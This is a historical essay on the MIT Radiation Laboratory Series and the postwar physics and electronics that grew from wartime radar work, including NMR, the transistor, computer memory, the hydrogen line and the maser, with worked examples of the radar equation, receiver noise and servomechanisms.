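A graduate student or an engineer at a small firm could now learn microwave engineering without a security clearance. The books covered much practical detail as well as theory. Knight's (2013) *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* lists chapters on building magnetrons, manufacturing crystals, and installing and maintaining radar beacons. The volume on measurement ends with a list of companies that made microwave equipment, and *Crystal Rectifiers* lists the types of crystal then available and their specifications. Such details would have saved a newcomer a lot of trial and error, though they couldn't replace an experienced colleague.

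DuBridge wrote that the development of components filled most of the pages in the series, but that the editors had still left out much of that work for lack of space.

A calculation in the first volume shows why components mattered so much. The volume's second chapter, by the physicist Edward Purcell, covers the radar equation, which predicts how far away a set can detect a target.

Suppose a transmitter sends out pulses of power P. If the power spread evenly in all directions, then at a distance R it would cover a sphere of area 4πR². A dish concentrates the power by a factor G, called its gain, so the power crossing each square metre at the target is PG/4πR². The target behaves as if it caught everything that fell on an area σ, its radar cross-section, and scattered it evenly in every direction. The echo therefore spreads over a second sphere of area 4πR² on the way back. A dish with collecting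 area A picks up an echo of power

S = PGAσ / (4πR²)²

The maximum range is the distance at which S has dropped to the weakest signal the receiver can detect, S_min. Solving for R gives

R_max = [PGAσ / ((4π)² S_min)]^(1/4)

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the night fighter's 75-centimetre dish has a gain of about 340 and an effective collecting area of about 0.27 square metres. With a 10-kilowatt transmitter, a bomber with a cross-section of 10 square metres and a receiver that can detect a trillionth of a watt, the equation gives a range of about 15 kilometres. The transmitter, bomber and receiver figures are round numbers for illustration, not those of an actual set.

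Doubling that range would take 2⁴, or 16, times as much power. A 160-kilowatt transmitter needs a larger pulse generator and power supply, and a fighter has little room for either. But S_min appears in the same fraction as P, so a receiver that could detect a signal one-sixteenth as strong would double the range with the original transmitter. Doubling the diameter of the dish would also work, because G and A would each become four times as large, but the larger dish would not fit in a fighter's nose.

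The equation also explains why the British receiver and the American transmitter did so well together in the trial of June 1941. If the American transmitter was twice as powerful and the British receiver twice as sensitive, the combined set would have had a range about 19 percent greater than either country's own set.

### Crystals and noise

A microwave receiver was hard to build because the vacuum tubes of the time could not usefully amplify a 10-centimetre signal. Electrons took too long to cross the tube, and the tube added too much electrical noise. Engineers therefore used a crystal rectifier to convert the echo to a lower frequency before amplifying it.

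The rectifier was a fine metal wire touching a small silicon crystal. Current flowed through the contact much more easily in one direction than in the other. Because of this asymmetry, the current depended partly on the square of the total voltage. A receiver fed the crystal two signals at once, such as an echo at 3,000 megahertz and a steady wave at 3,030 megahertz from a small klystron. Squaring the sum of two waves produces a term in which one wave multiplies the other, and that product contains a wave at the difference of their frequencies, in this case 30 megahertz, which ordinary tubes could amplify well.

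The crystal lost some of the signal in this process and added noise. Engineers describe the result with a noise figure F, the number of times noisier a receiver is than an ideal one. For a receiver with a crystal at the front,

F = L(t + F_a − 1)

where L is the factor by which the crystal weakens the signal, t is the crystal's noise compared with that of an ordinary resistor, and F_a is the noise figure of the amplifier that follows. With L = 4, t = 2 and F_a = 2, the receiver's noise figure is 12. A better crystal, with L = 3 and t = 1.5, brings it down to 7.5. That has the same effect as raising the transmitter's power by 60 percent, and the engineers only have to change a part small enough to hold between two fingers.

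The crystal was also fragile. Most radars used one dish to send and receive, so the crystal sat next to a transmitter of many kilowatts, and a tiny fraction of that power could destroy its contact. *Crystal Rectifiers* has a chapter on burnout, and a separate volume covers the duplexer, the switch that shut the receiver off during each pulse.

To make consistent crystals, wartime researchers had to learn how small impurities change silicon and germanium. A group at the University of Pennsylvania worked on silicon, which manufacturers preferred for radar because it tolerated temperature changes better. Another group at Purdue University studied germanium and produced rectifiers that withstood high reverse voltages. *Crystal Rectifiers* collected this work in 1948, including the manufacturing techniques, which would soon help people make transistors.

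*Threshold Signals*, which James Lawson and George Uhlenbeck edited, is about how weak an echo can be before noise hides it. In any receiver at room temperature, the random motion of electrons produces about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts of noise over the bandwidth needed for a one-microsecond pulse. A noise figure of 12 raises this to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. The trillionth of a watt in the earlier example is about 20 times as much.

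That margin is necessary because noise fluctuates, and an occasional burst looks like an echo. The chance that noise at any moment exceeds T times its average power is e⁻ᵀ, where e is about 2.718. Suppose a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and checks 300 different distances after each one. If it treats anything above 10 times the average noise as an echo, it will report about 14 false targets every second. If the threshold is 20 times the average, it will report one about every 27 minutes. By the radar equation, the higher threshold reduces the range by about 16 percent.

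Averaging recovers some of the loss. If the beam stays on a target for 16 pulses, the echo returns at the same distance each time, while the noise varies. Averaging the 16 returns cuts the noise fluctuations by a factor of four, the square root of 16. The receiver can then detect an echo about a quarter as strong, which increases the range by roughly 40 percent. In wartime sets, a screen that kept glowing after each pulse did part of this averaging, and the operator's eye did the rest.

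Operators had known from experience that some echoes were too faint to trust. The statistics let a designer calculate in advance what a radar set would miss and how often it would raise a false alarm. The same calculation works for any faint signal in noise.

### *Theory of Servomechanisms*

After detecting an aircraft, the Rad Lab's SCR-584 radar turned its own dish to follow it and passed the aircraft's position to a device from Bell Laboratories that aimed antiaircraft guns. According to the historian David Mindell, guns that used this equipment shot down 1,286 German flying bombs between 17 July and 31 August 1944, about a third of the attack. The guns also fired new shells that exploded when they came close to a target.

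The SCR-584's dish followed its target using a servomechanism, a device that measures its own error and drives a motor to reduce it. The physicist Hubert James, the engineer Nathaniel Nichols and the mathematician Ralph Phillips used this tracking system as one of the worked examples in *Theory of Servomechanisms* (1947).

The basic mathematics is short. Suppose the motor turns the dish by K times the error, where the error is the target's direction minus the dish's direction. Then

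output = K × (input − output), so output = K/(1 + K) × input

With K = 99, the dish turns through 99 percent of the target's angle. A larger K makes the dish more accurate.

But a motor takes time to respond, and the faster the target swings back and forth, the further the dish lags behind. At some frequency the lag reaches half a cycle. The correction then arrives just when the dish needs the opposite one, which makes K negative. If K reaches −1, the denominator 1 + K is zero and the dish swings back and forth even with no target to follow. Nyquist had found a way to tell from a plot of K at all frequencies whether a system would do this. Designers could therefore measure a motor and an amplifier separately and work out whether they would be stable together before connecting them.

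Chris Bissell, a historian of control engineering, describes two additions by the Rad Lab's group. One was the Nichols chart. Albert Hall, in another MIT laboratory, had drawn curves on Nyquist's plot from which an engineer could read how the finished system would respond. Nichols redrew them on a decibel scale, which was more convenient. The other was a chapter by the mathematician Witold Hurewicz on systems that receive their data in pulses. A radar gets data on its target's position only when an echo returns, so the usual mathematics of continuous signals does not quite apply. Hurewicz worked out a method that engineers later called the z-transform. The method became more useful from about 1959, when computers took over industrial control, because a computer also reads its instruments at intervals.

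The last three chapters deal with noise. A dish that responds quickly follows both the aircraft and the jitter in the radar's measurements, while one that responds slowly moves smoothly but falls behind. James and his colleagues calculated the settings that minimized the average squared error. This measure is easy to work with mathematically but not ideal for gunnery. Mindell notes, in discussing another wartime project that used it, that a shell that explodes more than about ten metres from its target is useless, however large the miss. A gunner would accept a few enormous misses in exchange for more hits, but squaring the errors penalizes enormous misses most.

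Mindell calls the book a canonical postwar text that, along with similar volumes from Bell Laboratories and MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, introduced a generation of engineers to a new discipline. Bissell calls it perhaps the most influential American publication of the 1940s in its field. Neither claims that control engineering depended on it. MIT's *The First Dozen Control Books in English* puts it ninth, after books by Hendrik Bode and LeRoy MacColl of Bell Laboratories, both from 1945. Hall described his methods in a confidential document in 1943 and published them openly after the war.

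Engineers in other countries had also found many of the same results. Bissell writes that researchers in several countries, including Arnold Tustin in Britain and Rudolf Oldenbourg and Hans Sartorius in Germany, independently worked out the basics of control with pulsed data during the war. This supports the argument of Stewart's committee that other countries would rediscover whatever the United States kept secret. It also suggests that without *Theory of Servomechanisms*, engineers would have learned most of its contents from other books within a few years. The Series probably mattered more in subjects that fewer people outside the wartime laboratories had worked on.

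Textbooks also leave things out. In *Textbooks and subtexts*, Bissell (1996) argues that by the end of the 1940s the new books on control presented a unified subject, with no trace of the disputes that had often broken out at engineering meetings just after the war. Bush had hoped that OSRD's records would preserve the failures of wartime research as well as its successes, so that nobody would repeat the failures. A good textbook is unlikely to record them, because its authors choose the methods that worked.

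### Sales and reception

By the spring of 1951, McGraw-Hill had sold over 150,000 copies, or more than 5,500 of each volume on average. Even if that figure includes the roughly 400 copies of each volume that OSRD bought, more than nine-tenths went to other buyers. Physics Today reported that the publisher had by then paid the Treasury over $80,000 in royalties, about 53 cents a copy. The royalties kept growing after the last technical volume appeared, so people evidently kept buying the books.

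A university library could afford a full set of the books more easily than a student could. Five volumes that John Pierce of Bell Laboratories reviewed in 1948 cost between $6.00 and $8.50 each, and at those prices a full set would have cost nearly $200.

The ten-year limit on copyright helped later readers. American copyright then normally lasted 28 years and an owner could renew it for another 28, so McGraw-Hill gave up most of the protection it could have had. Boston Technical Publishers reissued the control volume by James and colleagues in 1964, and Dover followed with an unaltered edition in 1965. Both publishers must have expected the book to sell, though it was already 17 years old.

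Pierce is a useful critic because he worked at Bell Laboratories, which Rabi had feared would end up with a monopoly. In June 1948 he reviewed the volumes on Loran, klystrons, duplexers and receivers. He called them "mines of information both theoretical and empirical" and thought that few books on similar subjects were as complete. He wrote that the klystron volume contained valuable material unavailable elsewhere, and few people were better placed to know, since Bell Laboratories had as much access to wartime microwave work as anyone.

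He also had reservations. He thought the books were less well organized because they had many authors, who wrote them as an assigned task and missed their deadline. Some authors neglected earlier work and left out references to it. The books contained a great deal of material and were new, but they could not be complete or entirely up to date.

In September, Pierce reviewed the volume on transmission circuits. He valued it mainly for its extensive measurements, though he also liked the section on filter theory. But he found a mistake in the first chapter, which stated as a fundamental fact that the electric and magnetic fields in any electromagnetic wave are at right angles. This "just is not so", he wrote. Bell's staff had read manuscripts for the Series before publication, so either nobody there had checked that chapter or they had missed the error. A thousand physicists who could now read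 the books were more likely to catch such errors than a few reviewers with clearances.

The complaint that the Series was out of date mattered less because many readers wanted the basic methods, which changed slowly. Buderi calls the Series an occupational bible for at least a generation of people who studied microwave electronics. An engineer recalls in Hackaday's *Remembering The MIT Radiation Laboratory* that his company bought a complete set in the late 1980s. He couldn't see why his colleagues were excited about books full of vacuum tubes and mechanical computers, and was surprised to find that they were of practical use. This is only one company's experience.

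### Why the government published it

Historians disagree about the purpose of the Series. Buderi stresses Rabi's fear of a Bell monopoly and credits the books with spreading the knowledge among universities, companies and government laboratories. Bissell, in a passage that MIT quotes, calls the Series "not only a technological statement, but also a political statement". In his view, it announced that the United States would lead the postwar world in science and technology as well as in economic and political power.

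The terms of publication fit Buderi's account well. OSRD limited the copyright and arranged for ordinary commercial sale, as an agency that wanted wide use would. In his foreword to the volumes, DuBridge gave the material's value to science and engineering as the reason for publishing it as soon as security permitted. Rabi's fear that Bell would keep microwave engineering to itself, though, may have been exaggerated. Bode and MacColl had published important wartime methods from Bell Laboratories before the Series began to appear, and the company had helped with the Series itself. It would hardly have done that if it had meant to keep the field to itself. Rabi could not have known in 1944 how Bell would behave, so his fear could still have been his real motive.

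There is less direct evidence for Bissell's reading. The government sent copies abroad, and a set of 27 large volumes from one laboratory must have impressed the foreign engineers who received them. Bush wrote in 1953 that he hoped OSRD's records would strengthen the country's current military research, a national aim but not quite the one Bissell describes. But Ridenour took care to include British work and wrote that the free world was deeply indebted to Britain's radar laboratories, and DuBridge dedicated the volumes to contributors in both countries. People who mainly wanted to advertise American leadership would probably have shared less credit.

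Bissell may be right about how the books looked from abroad, even if their editors had no such plan. The two aims were also compatible, because officials who agreed with Stewart's committee could spread the knowledge as widely as possible and still expect their own country to stay ahead.

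## What physics and electronics built on the wartime work, 1945–1960

The first major discovery to come out of radar research was made in December 1945, before McGraw-Hill had printed any of the Series. Several later discoveries also came before the volumes that described the techniques behind them, so researchers must have gained much of that knowledge some other way.

Wartime work could reach postwar physics and electronics through four channels. Physicists could read about a technique in a book, journal or released report, or they could have learned it in a wartime laboratory and taken the skill to their next job. They could also get surplus military radar equipment, or the Army, Navy and Air Force could pay them to continue the work. A government that releases documents after a war opens only the first channel, so it matters how much of the work spread through the other three.

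### A radar set that failed in humid weather

Several of the discoveries go back to a mistake in choosing a radar wavelength. Purcell, who wrote the chapter on the radar equation, headed the Rad Lab's group for fundamental developments, which was trying to make radar work at about 1 centimetre. In an interview, *Edward M. Purcell* (Bryant, 1991), he recalled that he and a few others settled on 1.25 centimetres at a meeting at Columbia, because their tubes already worked near that wavelength and the number was easy to remember. His group ran a test set from a roof at MIT. Through the spring of 1943, he said, every new component was better than the one it replaced, but the range kept getting worse.

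The air was getting damper as the weather warmed, and water vapour absorbs radio waves near that wavelength. A molecule can have only certain energies, and it absorbs a wave strongly when the wave's frequency f fits the gap between two of them, so that hf = E₂ − E₁, where h is Planck's constant. Water has a pair of levels whose gap corresponds to a wavelength of about 1.35 centimetres. John Van Vleck, a theoretical physicist at Harvard and the Rad Lab, identified the pair from infrared spectra that a Michigan laboratory had measured just before the war. Purcell took the blame himself, and thought that somebody who had studied those spectra could have warned the group about the absorption, though not its exact wavelength.

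This may be a rare visible case of secrecy doing harm by keeping outsiders away. Anyone could read the spectra, but only people who knew the secret wavelength had reason to check it against them. The evidence is weak, though, because the calculation was hard and outside spectroscopists might have missed the problem too.

The services lost much of their interest in the 1.25-centimetre radar. The physicists kept theirs in how matter absorbs radio waves.

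### Nuclear magnetic resonance, December 1945

In the autumn of 1945, Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound were still on the Rad Lab's payroll because they were writing for the Series. At lunch one day Purcell asked whether they could detect the magnetism of atomic nuclei in an ordinary solid. Rabi had detected it before the war in beams of molecules in a vacuum. Pake (1993), in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance in Bulk Matter*, describes Purcell's idea as a natural next step from the water vapour problem, since in both cases matter absorbs a radio wave whose frequency matches the gap between two energy levels.

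The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field it has two possible energies, one when it points with the field and one when it points against it. The frequency that flips it from one to the other is proportional to the field B:

f = 42.58 × B

with f in megahertz and B in tesla. The Harvard magnet gave about 0.71 tesla, so the protons should have absorbed at 42.58 × 0.71, or about 30 megahertz. That is far below microwave frequencies, but it is close to the frequency to which many radar receivers converted their echoes, so the three men knew very well how to amplify it.

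The signal was extremely weak because only the small excess of protons in the lower state produced a net loss of energy from the wave. A proton that starts in the upper state gives back as much energy as one in the lower state absorbs, and at room temperature the two groups are almost equal in number. The excess, as a fraction of all the protons, is hf/2kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 30 megahertz this is about 2.5 in a million.

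They also worried about how quickly the protons could pass energy to the material around them. As protons absorb energy, the surplus shrinks and the absorption fades unless they can pass that energy on. Bloembergen, Purcell and Pound later worked out how fast this happens in *Relaxation Effects in Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Absorption* (1948), but in 1945 nobody knew. Torrey adapted a prewar theory and concluded that the protons would settle within several hours at worst.

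Horowitz (2019), in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance*, recounts that Purcell turned the magnet on at about seven in the morning on Saturday 15 December, in a shed attached to the Harvard physics building. His colleague Curry Street owned the magnet and had used it to study cosmic rays. The sample was paraffin wax from a grocery shop. It was full of hydrogen, and Pound knew from microwave work that it would otherwise absorb very little of the radio wave. For most of the day the men varied the magnet's current around 73 amperes, where they expected the signal, and saw nothing. Then Pound suggested turning the current all the way up. As they brought it down again, the signal appeared at 80 amperes. Their estimate of the field had been off by only 2 percent, but the iron was nearly saturated, so that small increase in field took a much larger increase in current. Protons in paraffin turned out to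 settle in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so Purcell had not needed to turn the magnet on so early.

The wartime work contributed to the discovery through both people and equipment. Much of the apparatus was leftover radar gear, and Purcell told Bryant that the Rad Lab had taught the group how to design an experiment around a very weak signal. The money for the Series also helped unintentionally by paying the salaries of Torrey, Pound and Purcell, who admitted to being slow with their chapters. Torrey's *Crystal Rectifiers*, Pound's *Microwave Mixers* and Purcell's part of *Principles of Microwave Circuits* came out in 1948, more than two years after the discovery.

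Felix Bloch, William Hansen and Martin Packard at Stanford found the same effect independently. Pake gives the dates of the two letters to the *Physical Review* as 24 December 1945 and 29 January 1946. The Stanford group detected the voltage that the turning protons induced in a coil, rather than measuring absorbed energy. They had also come from radar. Bloch had worked at Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed ways to jam enemy radar, and Hansen had lectured on microwaves at the Rad Lab, weekly for a time.

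Physicists would very likely have found nuclear resonance in solids and liquids within a few years even without the war. In his Nobel lecture, *The principle of nuclear induction*, Bloch (1952) traced both the method and the problem to spectroscopy from long before radar. The Dutch physicist Cornelis Gorter had looked for the effect in crystals in 1936 and again in 1942 without success, probably because his crystals took too long to settle. Radar work gave two groups the skill to find it as soon as they were free to look.

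Purcell reported in *Research in nuclear magnetism* (1952) that other physicists were using resonance as a tool. Anyone with the equivalent of a radio receiver could measure a magnetic field to about 1 part in 40,000 by finding the frequency at which protons absorbed energy. Chemists had learned that this frequency shifts slightly with the electrons around each proton. Ordinary alcohol therefore gives three signals, with strengths in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, which match the numbers of hydrogen atoms in the three parts of the molecule. Hospital scanners use the same resonance, but they came decades later, and Purcell had not foreseen them.

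### Columbia, 1947

Columbia's wartime radiation laboratory stayed open after the war. Willis Lamb, a theorist who had joined it in 1943, used its microwave techniques to test a prediction of Paul Dirac's theory, that two states of the hydrogen atom, 2S and 2P, have exactly the same energy. Earlier physicists had tried to check this with visible light, but the spectral lines were too blurred to settle it.

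Lamb and his student Robert Retherford fired electrons at a beam of hydrogen atoms, which put a few of the atoms into the long-lived 2S state. When those atoms hit a metal plate, they knocked electrons out of it, and Lamb and Retherford measured the resulting current. They then shone microwaves across the beam. If the frequency matched the energy gap between the 2S and 2P states, atoms moved to 2P, lost their energy almost at once and could no longer knock electrons out of the plate, so the current fell. In the spring of 1947 they found a gap of about 1,000 megahertz where Dirac's theory predicted none.

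Polykarp Kusch, who had been at the meeting that chose the 1.25-centimetre wavelength, found in the same laboratory and year that the electron is slightly more magnetic than Dirac's theory predicted. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Lamb and Kusch attributed both results to the interaction of electrons with electromagnetic radiation. Physics World describes the Lamb shift as crucial evidence for quantum electrodynamics, the theory that replaced Dirac's account.

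Lamb did not need a book on microwaves. According to the Nobel Prize's *Willis E. Lamb*, he worked at the Columbia laboratory until 1951, so the people, the room and the skill had stayed in one place.

### From crystal rectifiers to the transistor

On 16 December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories amplified a signal with a small piece of germanium. Their device, the first transistor, had two fine metal contacts about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, where a radar crystal had one. A small change in the current through one contact caused a larger change in the power the other delivered.

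The device needed germanium of a quality that hardly anyone could have made in 1940. During the war, groups at Purdue, Pennsylvania and Bell had learned to purify germanium and silicon and to add traces of other elements on purpose. Much of that skill was hard to write down. Purcell went to England with Rabi in the summer of 1942 and spent a day or two at the General Electric Company there to ask how it made crystals that could survive a strong pulse. He told Bryant that he came home with a thick stack of notes on recipes nobody really understood, and that he held a seminar to pass them on.

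*Crystal Rectifiers* came out in 1948, too late to help Bardeen and Brattain, but their employer, Bell, had shared in the research from the start. Access to that research was not enough to produce a transistor. At Purdue, Ralph Bray had noticed that germanium conducted strangely well under short, strong pulses. Physicists later recognized this as the effect that makes a transistor work. But Bray's group was studying germanium and had no particular reason to want an amplifier, while Bell, as a telephone company, had wanted one for years.

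The book could still help people who came to the subject after 1948. In Britain, the radar establishment at Malvern could draw on its own experience. According to Purbeck Radar, a British history trust, W. B. Lewis started a physics department there after the war to do basic research on materials. The department's work led to semiconductor infrared detectors.

### Computer memory

The designers of the first electronic computers needed to store thousands of digits, and vacuum tubes were too expensive and unreliable to hold them all. Radar engineers had already built two devices that could store them, both meant to filter out radar echoes from the ground.

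A radar set could pick out moving aircraft by storing the echoes from one pulse and subtracting them from the echoes of the next, which cancelled the echoes from anything that had not moved. At 1,000 pulses a second, it had to store the echoes for a thousandth of a second. Engineers did this by turning the signal into sound and sending it down a tube of mercury. Sound travels through mercury at about 1,450 metres a second, so a tube 1.45 metres long gave the right delay. Computer designers made the tube into a memory by feeding its output back into its input, so that the digits kept circulating. At half a million digits a second, a tube of that length held 500 digits.

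J. Presper Eckert, who had worked on mercury delay lines for radar at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed using them for computer memory. Maurice Wilkes, another former radar researcher, used them at Cambridge in the EDSAC, which ran its first program in May 1949.

The second device stored a pattern as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. Frederic Williams, a radar engineer from Malvern, saw American experiments with it when he came to MIT after the war to help write and edit *Waveforms* and *Electronic Time Measurements*. The charge leaked away in a fraction of a second, so back in Britain Williams had the circuit read each spot and rewrite it before it faded. He and Tom Kilburn built a small computer at Manchester around one of these tubes, and on 21 June 1948 it ran a program held in its own electronic memory. The Series did contribute to this work, but through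 Williams's trip to MIT, since *Waveforms* did not go on sale until a year later.

### The radiometer and the hydrogen line

Robert Dicke, a physicist in Purcell's group, invented a receiver for measuring the faint radio noise that every warm object gives off. Purcell stressed to Bryant that he had contributed nothing to the invention himself, but that Rabi had protected the group's freedom to pursue an idea with no obvious use.

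The noise from the object was far weaker than the noise from the receiver. A receiver 12 times as noisy as an ideal one produces as much noise as an object at about 3,500 kelvin. If its amplification drifts by 1 percent, the reading changes by 35 kelvin, enough to hide most things a physicist might want to measure. Dicke therefore spun a small disk in and out of the waveguide, the metal pipe that led to the receiver. The receiver alternately picked up noise from outside and from the disk, whose temperature he knew, and he amplified only the part of the signal that varied in step with the disk. A slow drift affected both halves of the cycle equally, so it largely cancelled.

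The random noise remained, and averaging reduced it. The smallest difference the instrument could detect was about

ΔT = 2T/√(Bt)

where T is the receiver's noise temperature, B its bandwidth and t the averaging time. The factor of 2 is the price of spending half the time on the disk and then subtracting one noisy reading from another. With T = 3,500 kelvin, a bandwidth of 10 megahertz and one second of averaging, ΔT is about 2.2 kelvin. Those are round numbers, but they show how a poor receiver could measure something more than a thousand times fainter than its own noise.

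Dicke's radiometer could detect a lit cigarette. Its first serious use was to measure the water vapour that had ruined the group's radar. Dicke described the instrument in a journal in 1946, well before the Series was complete.

Astronomers also built on the wartime work. In 1944 Hendrik van de Hulst, a student in the occupied Netherlands, had predicted that hydrogen atoms in space would give off radio waves 21 centimetres long. The atom's proton and electron each have a spin, which makes them act as magnets, and the atom has slightly more energy when the two spins point the same way. When the electron's spin flips to point the opposite way, the atom emits the difference as a wave at 1,420 megahertz. An atom does this only about once in ten million years, but the galaxy contains an enormous number of hydrogen atoms.

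Purcell and his student Harold Ewen detected the line in the spring of 1951 with a horn antenna that stuck out of a window at Harvard. Their receiver switched between two nearby frequencies, rather than between two sources as Dicke's had, so that only the hydrogen signal varied. Purcell recalled that, to find this signal, they laid the recorder's paper tape along the corridor and looked down its length for a bump.

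A Dutch group confirmed the result within weeks, using a dish from a German wartime radar. Australian astronomers also confirmed it, working in the radiophysics laboratory that Bowen, a member of the Tizard mission, now ran. Astronomers could use the line to map the galaxy's cold hydrogen, which gives off no visible light.

### Ammonia and the maser

Ammonia also absorbs strongly at about 1.25 centimetres. Two Michigan physicists, Cleeton and Williams, had shown in 1934 that it absorbed in this region, though their equipment was too crude to reveal much detail. *Invention of LASER* calls theirs the first report of spectroscopy at microwave frequencies. During the war, Victor Neher of the Rad Lab let some ammonia into a waveguide for fun. He was horrified by how much it absorbed, and it took him a long time to get the gas out again.

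After 1945, the government sold surplus radar components at bargain prices, and physicists used them to study how water and many other molecules absorb microwaves, according to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*. One of these physicists wrote in 1948 that he knew of only one prewar paper on the subject. This was probably the easiest postwar field to enter for someone who had never worked in a radar laboratory, because the main apparatus was for sale.

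Charles Townes, who did the most with ammonia, had worked on wartime radar himself. According to Nokia's page about the laser, Mervin Kelly, the director at Bell Laboratories, told Townes's group that they would start work on a radar bombing system on Monday. Townes was not enthusiastic, but the work led him to microwave spectroscopy, which he took to Columbia in 1948.

Townes wanted a source of waves shorter than any tube could make. A molecule in its upper state gives up energy when a wave of the right frequency passes, which strengthens the wave. Ordinarily slightly more molecules are in the lower state, by about 0.4 percent for ammonia at room temperature, so the gas as a whole weakens the wave. Townes planned to remove the lower-state molecules by sending a beam of ammonia through an electric field that drew the upper-state molecules towards the middle and pushed the others out. The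 remaining molecules would then enter a metal box tuned to the right wavelength. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings dates the idea to the early hours of 26 April 1951, when Townes sketched it on an envelope in a Washington square. He was in the city for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short waves.

The first working maser dates from 1954, according to *What Would Cats Chase If Not For This?* in Columbia News. Townes chose the name, which stands for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation. The laser does the same thing with light. The beam technique came from Rabi's prewar laboratory. Radar led Townes to choose ammonia, because he already had equipment for its wavelength and had studied the gas closely. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov built a maser independently in Moscow, without access to either laboratory's staff.

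### Did the books start these fields?

Buderi and others credit the Radiation Laboratory Series with spreading wartime knowledge into postwar science. The dates show that this is possible for some fields but not others.

| Result | Date | A volume on the technique behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | December 1945 | *Microwave Receivers*, 1948 |
| Lamb shift | Spring 1947 | *Technique of Microwave Measurements*, 1947 |
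| Transistor | December 1947 | *Crystal Rectifiers*, 1948 |
| Cathode-ray memory | June 1948 | *Waveforms*, 1949 |
| 21-centimetre hydrogen line | Spring 1951 | *Threshold Signals*, 1950 |
| Ammonia maser | 1954 | *Klystrons and Microwave Triodes*, 1948 |

The first four discoverers or groups could not have learned what they needed from these books, which came out just as they were finishing at the earliest. The last two could have, but Purcell had helped to write the Series and Townes had spent the war designing radar. In every row at least one of the people responsible had worked on radar, or on the crystals and jamming equipment that went with it. If the government had lifted the secrecy agreements but released nothing in print, most of these results would probably have come at about the same time.

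This sample is biased, though, because Nobel prizes and famous firsts go to people who are early, and the earliest were bound to be those who had the knowledge before anyone published it. The books would have mattered more to people who came second or whose useful work no historian has written about.

McGraw-Hill's sales suggest that many readers had no colleague to ask. Even if all 1,200 of the Rad Lab's scientists and engineers had bought every volume, about 70 percent of the copies sold by 1951 would have gone to buyers other than them and OSRD. Some of those buyers came from other wartime laboratories, but many must have been universities, firms and students without such a colleague. Sales of surplus wartime equipment would have added to the demand for the books. A physicist at a small college could buy a klystron for very little, but it came with no instructions for measuring the spectrum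 of a gas, and *Technique of Microwave Measurements* was the obvious place to look.

Readers abroad probably depended on print most of all. Purcell mentioned in 1952 that a Tokyo group had used proton resonance to prove that a particular ion exists in certain acid crystals, without knowing that an Oxford group was doing the same. Japanese physicists, unlike the British, had been shut out of the wartime radar exchange. The Tokyo group must have relied mainly on published work, though that would have included journal articles as well as books. The Soviet Union is a clearer case. The Moscow publisher Sovetskoe Radio issued *Crystal Rectifiers* in Russian in 1950 and *Threshold Signals* in 1952. By then no Soviet engineer could hope to visit MIT. Stewart's committee had accepted that possible enemies would read whatever the United States released.

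Purcell suggested to Bryant that somebody find out how many copies of each volume had sold over the years, because the differences between fields would be informative. He thought a few volumes, such as the one on mechanical computing linkages, were as obsolete as the slide rule. Others were still in demand, and people had tried to buy his copy from him.

### The Research Laboratory of Electronics

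MIT's leaders began planning for the end of the war before Rabi proposed his books. In August 1944 Compton met four professors to discuss a peacetime electronics laboratory. John Slater, the head of physics, wanted his department to run it jointly with electrical engineering, because wartime microwave research had belonged to both.

When the Rad Lab closed, the armed services agreed to pay for its basic research division for another six months and handed over about a million dollars' worth of surplus equipment. In March 1946 they set up a joint programme to fund electronics laboratories at MIT, Harvard and Columbia. The Research Laboratory of Electronics opened at MIT on 1 July, in a plywood building the Rad Lab had put up during the war. Julius Stratton, who had worked on Loran, was its first director.

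The new laboratory was much smaller than the Rad Lab. It began with 17 professors and 27 other staff, plus graduate students. Only 26 people came from the Rad Lab's staff, but they stayed together in familiar rooms, with instruments they had helped design. The services gave the laboratory $600,000 a year, more than the entire cost of preparing the Series, and MIT added $50,000.

A special rule let people with wartime experience be research associates and graduate students at the same time. This suited the many young men who had interrupted a degree to build radar, and it put them beside students who had never seen a radar set. The students presumably had the Series to read, but much of what the radar builders knew was tacit and could not be learned from a book. A newcomer could pick it up by working with them. By the early 1960s the laboratory had trained about 300 PhDs and 600 master's students,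 many of whom went on to teach or work elsewhere.

The laboratory's main contract did not restrict publication, but one of its first large jobs was a secret Navy project on guided missiles. Many students wrote open theses on general problems that came out of that project. After the Korean War began in 1950, the Pentagon asked the laboratory to double its budget and take on more applied military work. A year later, MIT responded by setting up a separate organization, Lincoln Laboratory, for air defence. Many of the military projects moved there, which let the older laboratory concentrate on basic research.

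### Military money and the direction of physics

Paul Forman, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution, has done the most to trace radar equipment through postwar physics. In a 1995 survey with some 500 references, he traced its use in most of the fields described above and in several others, including particle accelerators, magnetic materials and the behaviour of liquid helium. He also covered ideas that physicists had taken from radar, such as thinking about an experiment in terms of signal and noise. He described what physicists had been doing at the highest radio frequencies before the war, so that readers could ask whether they had gone back to their old questions or taken up new ones.

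In an earlier article, from 1987, Forman argued that military money changed the direction of American physics. By his figures, which Kaiser gives in the lecture slides *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military provided 96 percent of research funds for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Wang summarizes the argument in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995), writing that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". They believed they were choosing their own problems, but they were choosing among problems that interested their sponsors. Stuart Leslie's book on MIT and Stanford takes a similar view. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie held that the military set the pattern for postwar science in many disciplines.

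The historian Daniel Kevles disagreed with Forman. In Wang's account, Kevles thought that military work had made physics more diverse, and that most physicists welcomed this and were content to serve national security, especially once the Korean War had started. But physicists could have been content even if military work had quietly changed what they thought about, which is roughly what Forman believed had happened. The claim about diversity is a better reply to Forman because it concerns what physicists studied. If military money added new subjects without taking people away from the old ones, physics lost nothing by it.

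The history of science journal *Isis* published another reply, *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006). It covers quantum electronics, the field of the maser and the laser, which critics of military funding often use as their main example. The article uses physicists' papers to show that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental questions at once, and that each kind of work helped the other. Its main case is Marlan Scully, whose career began after 1960, so it offers less evidence about the years when the military paid for nearly everything.

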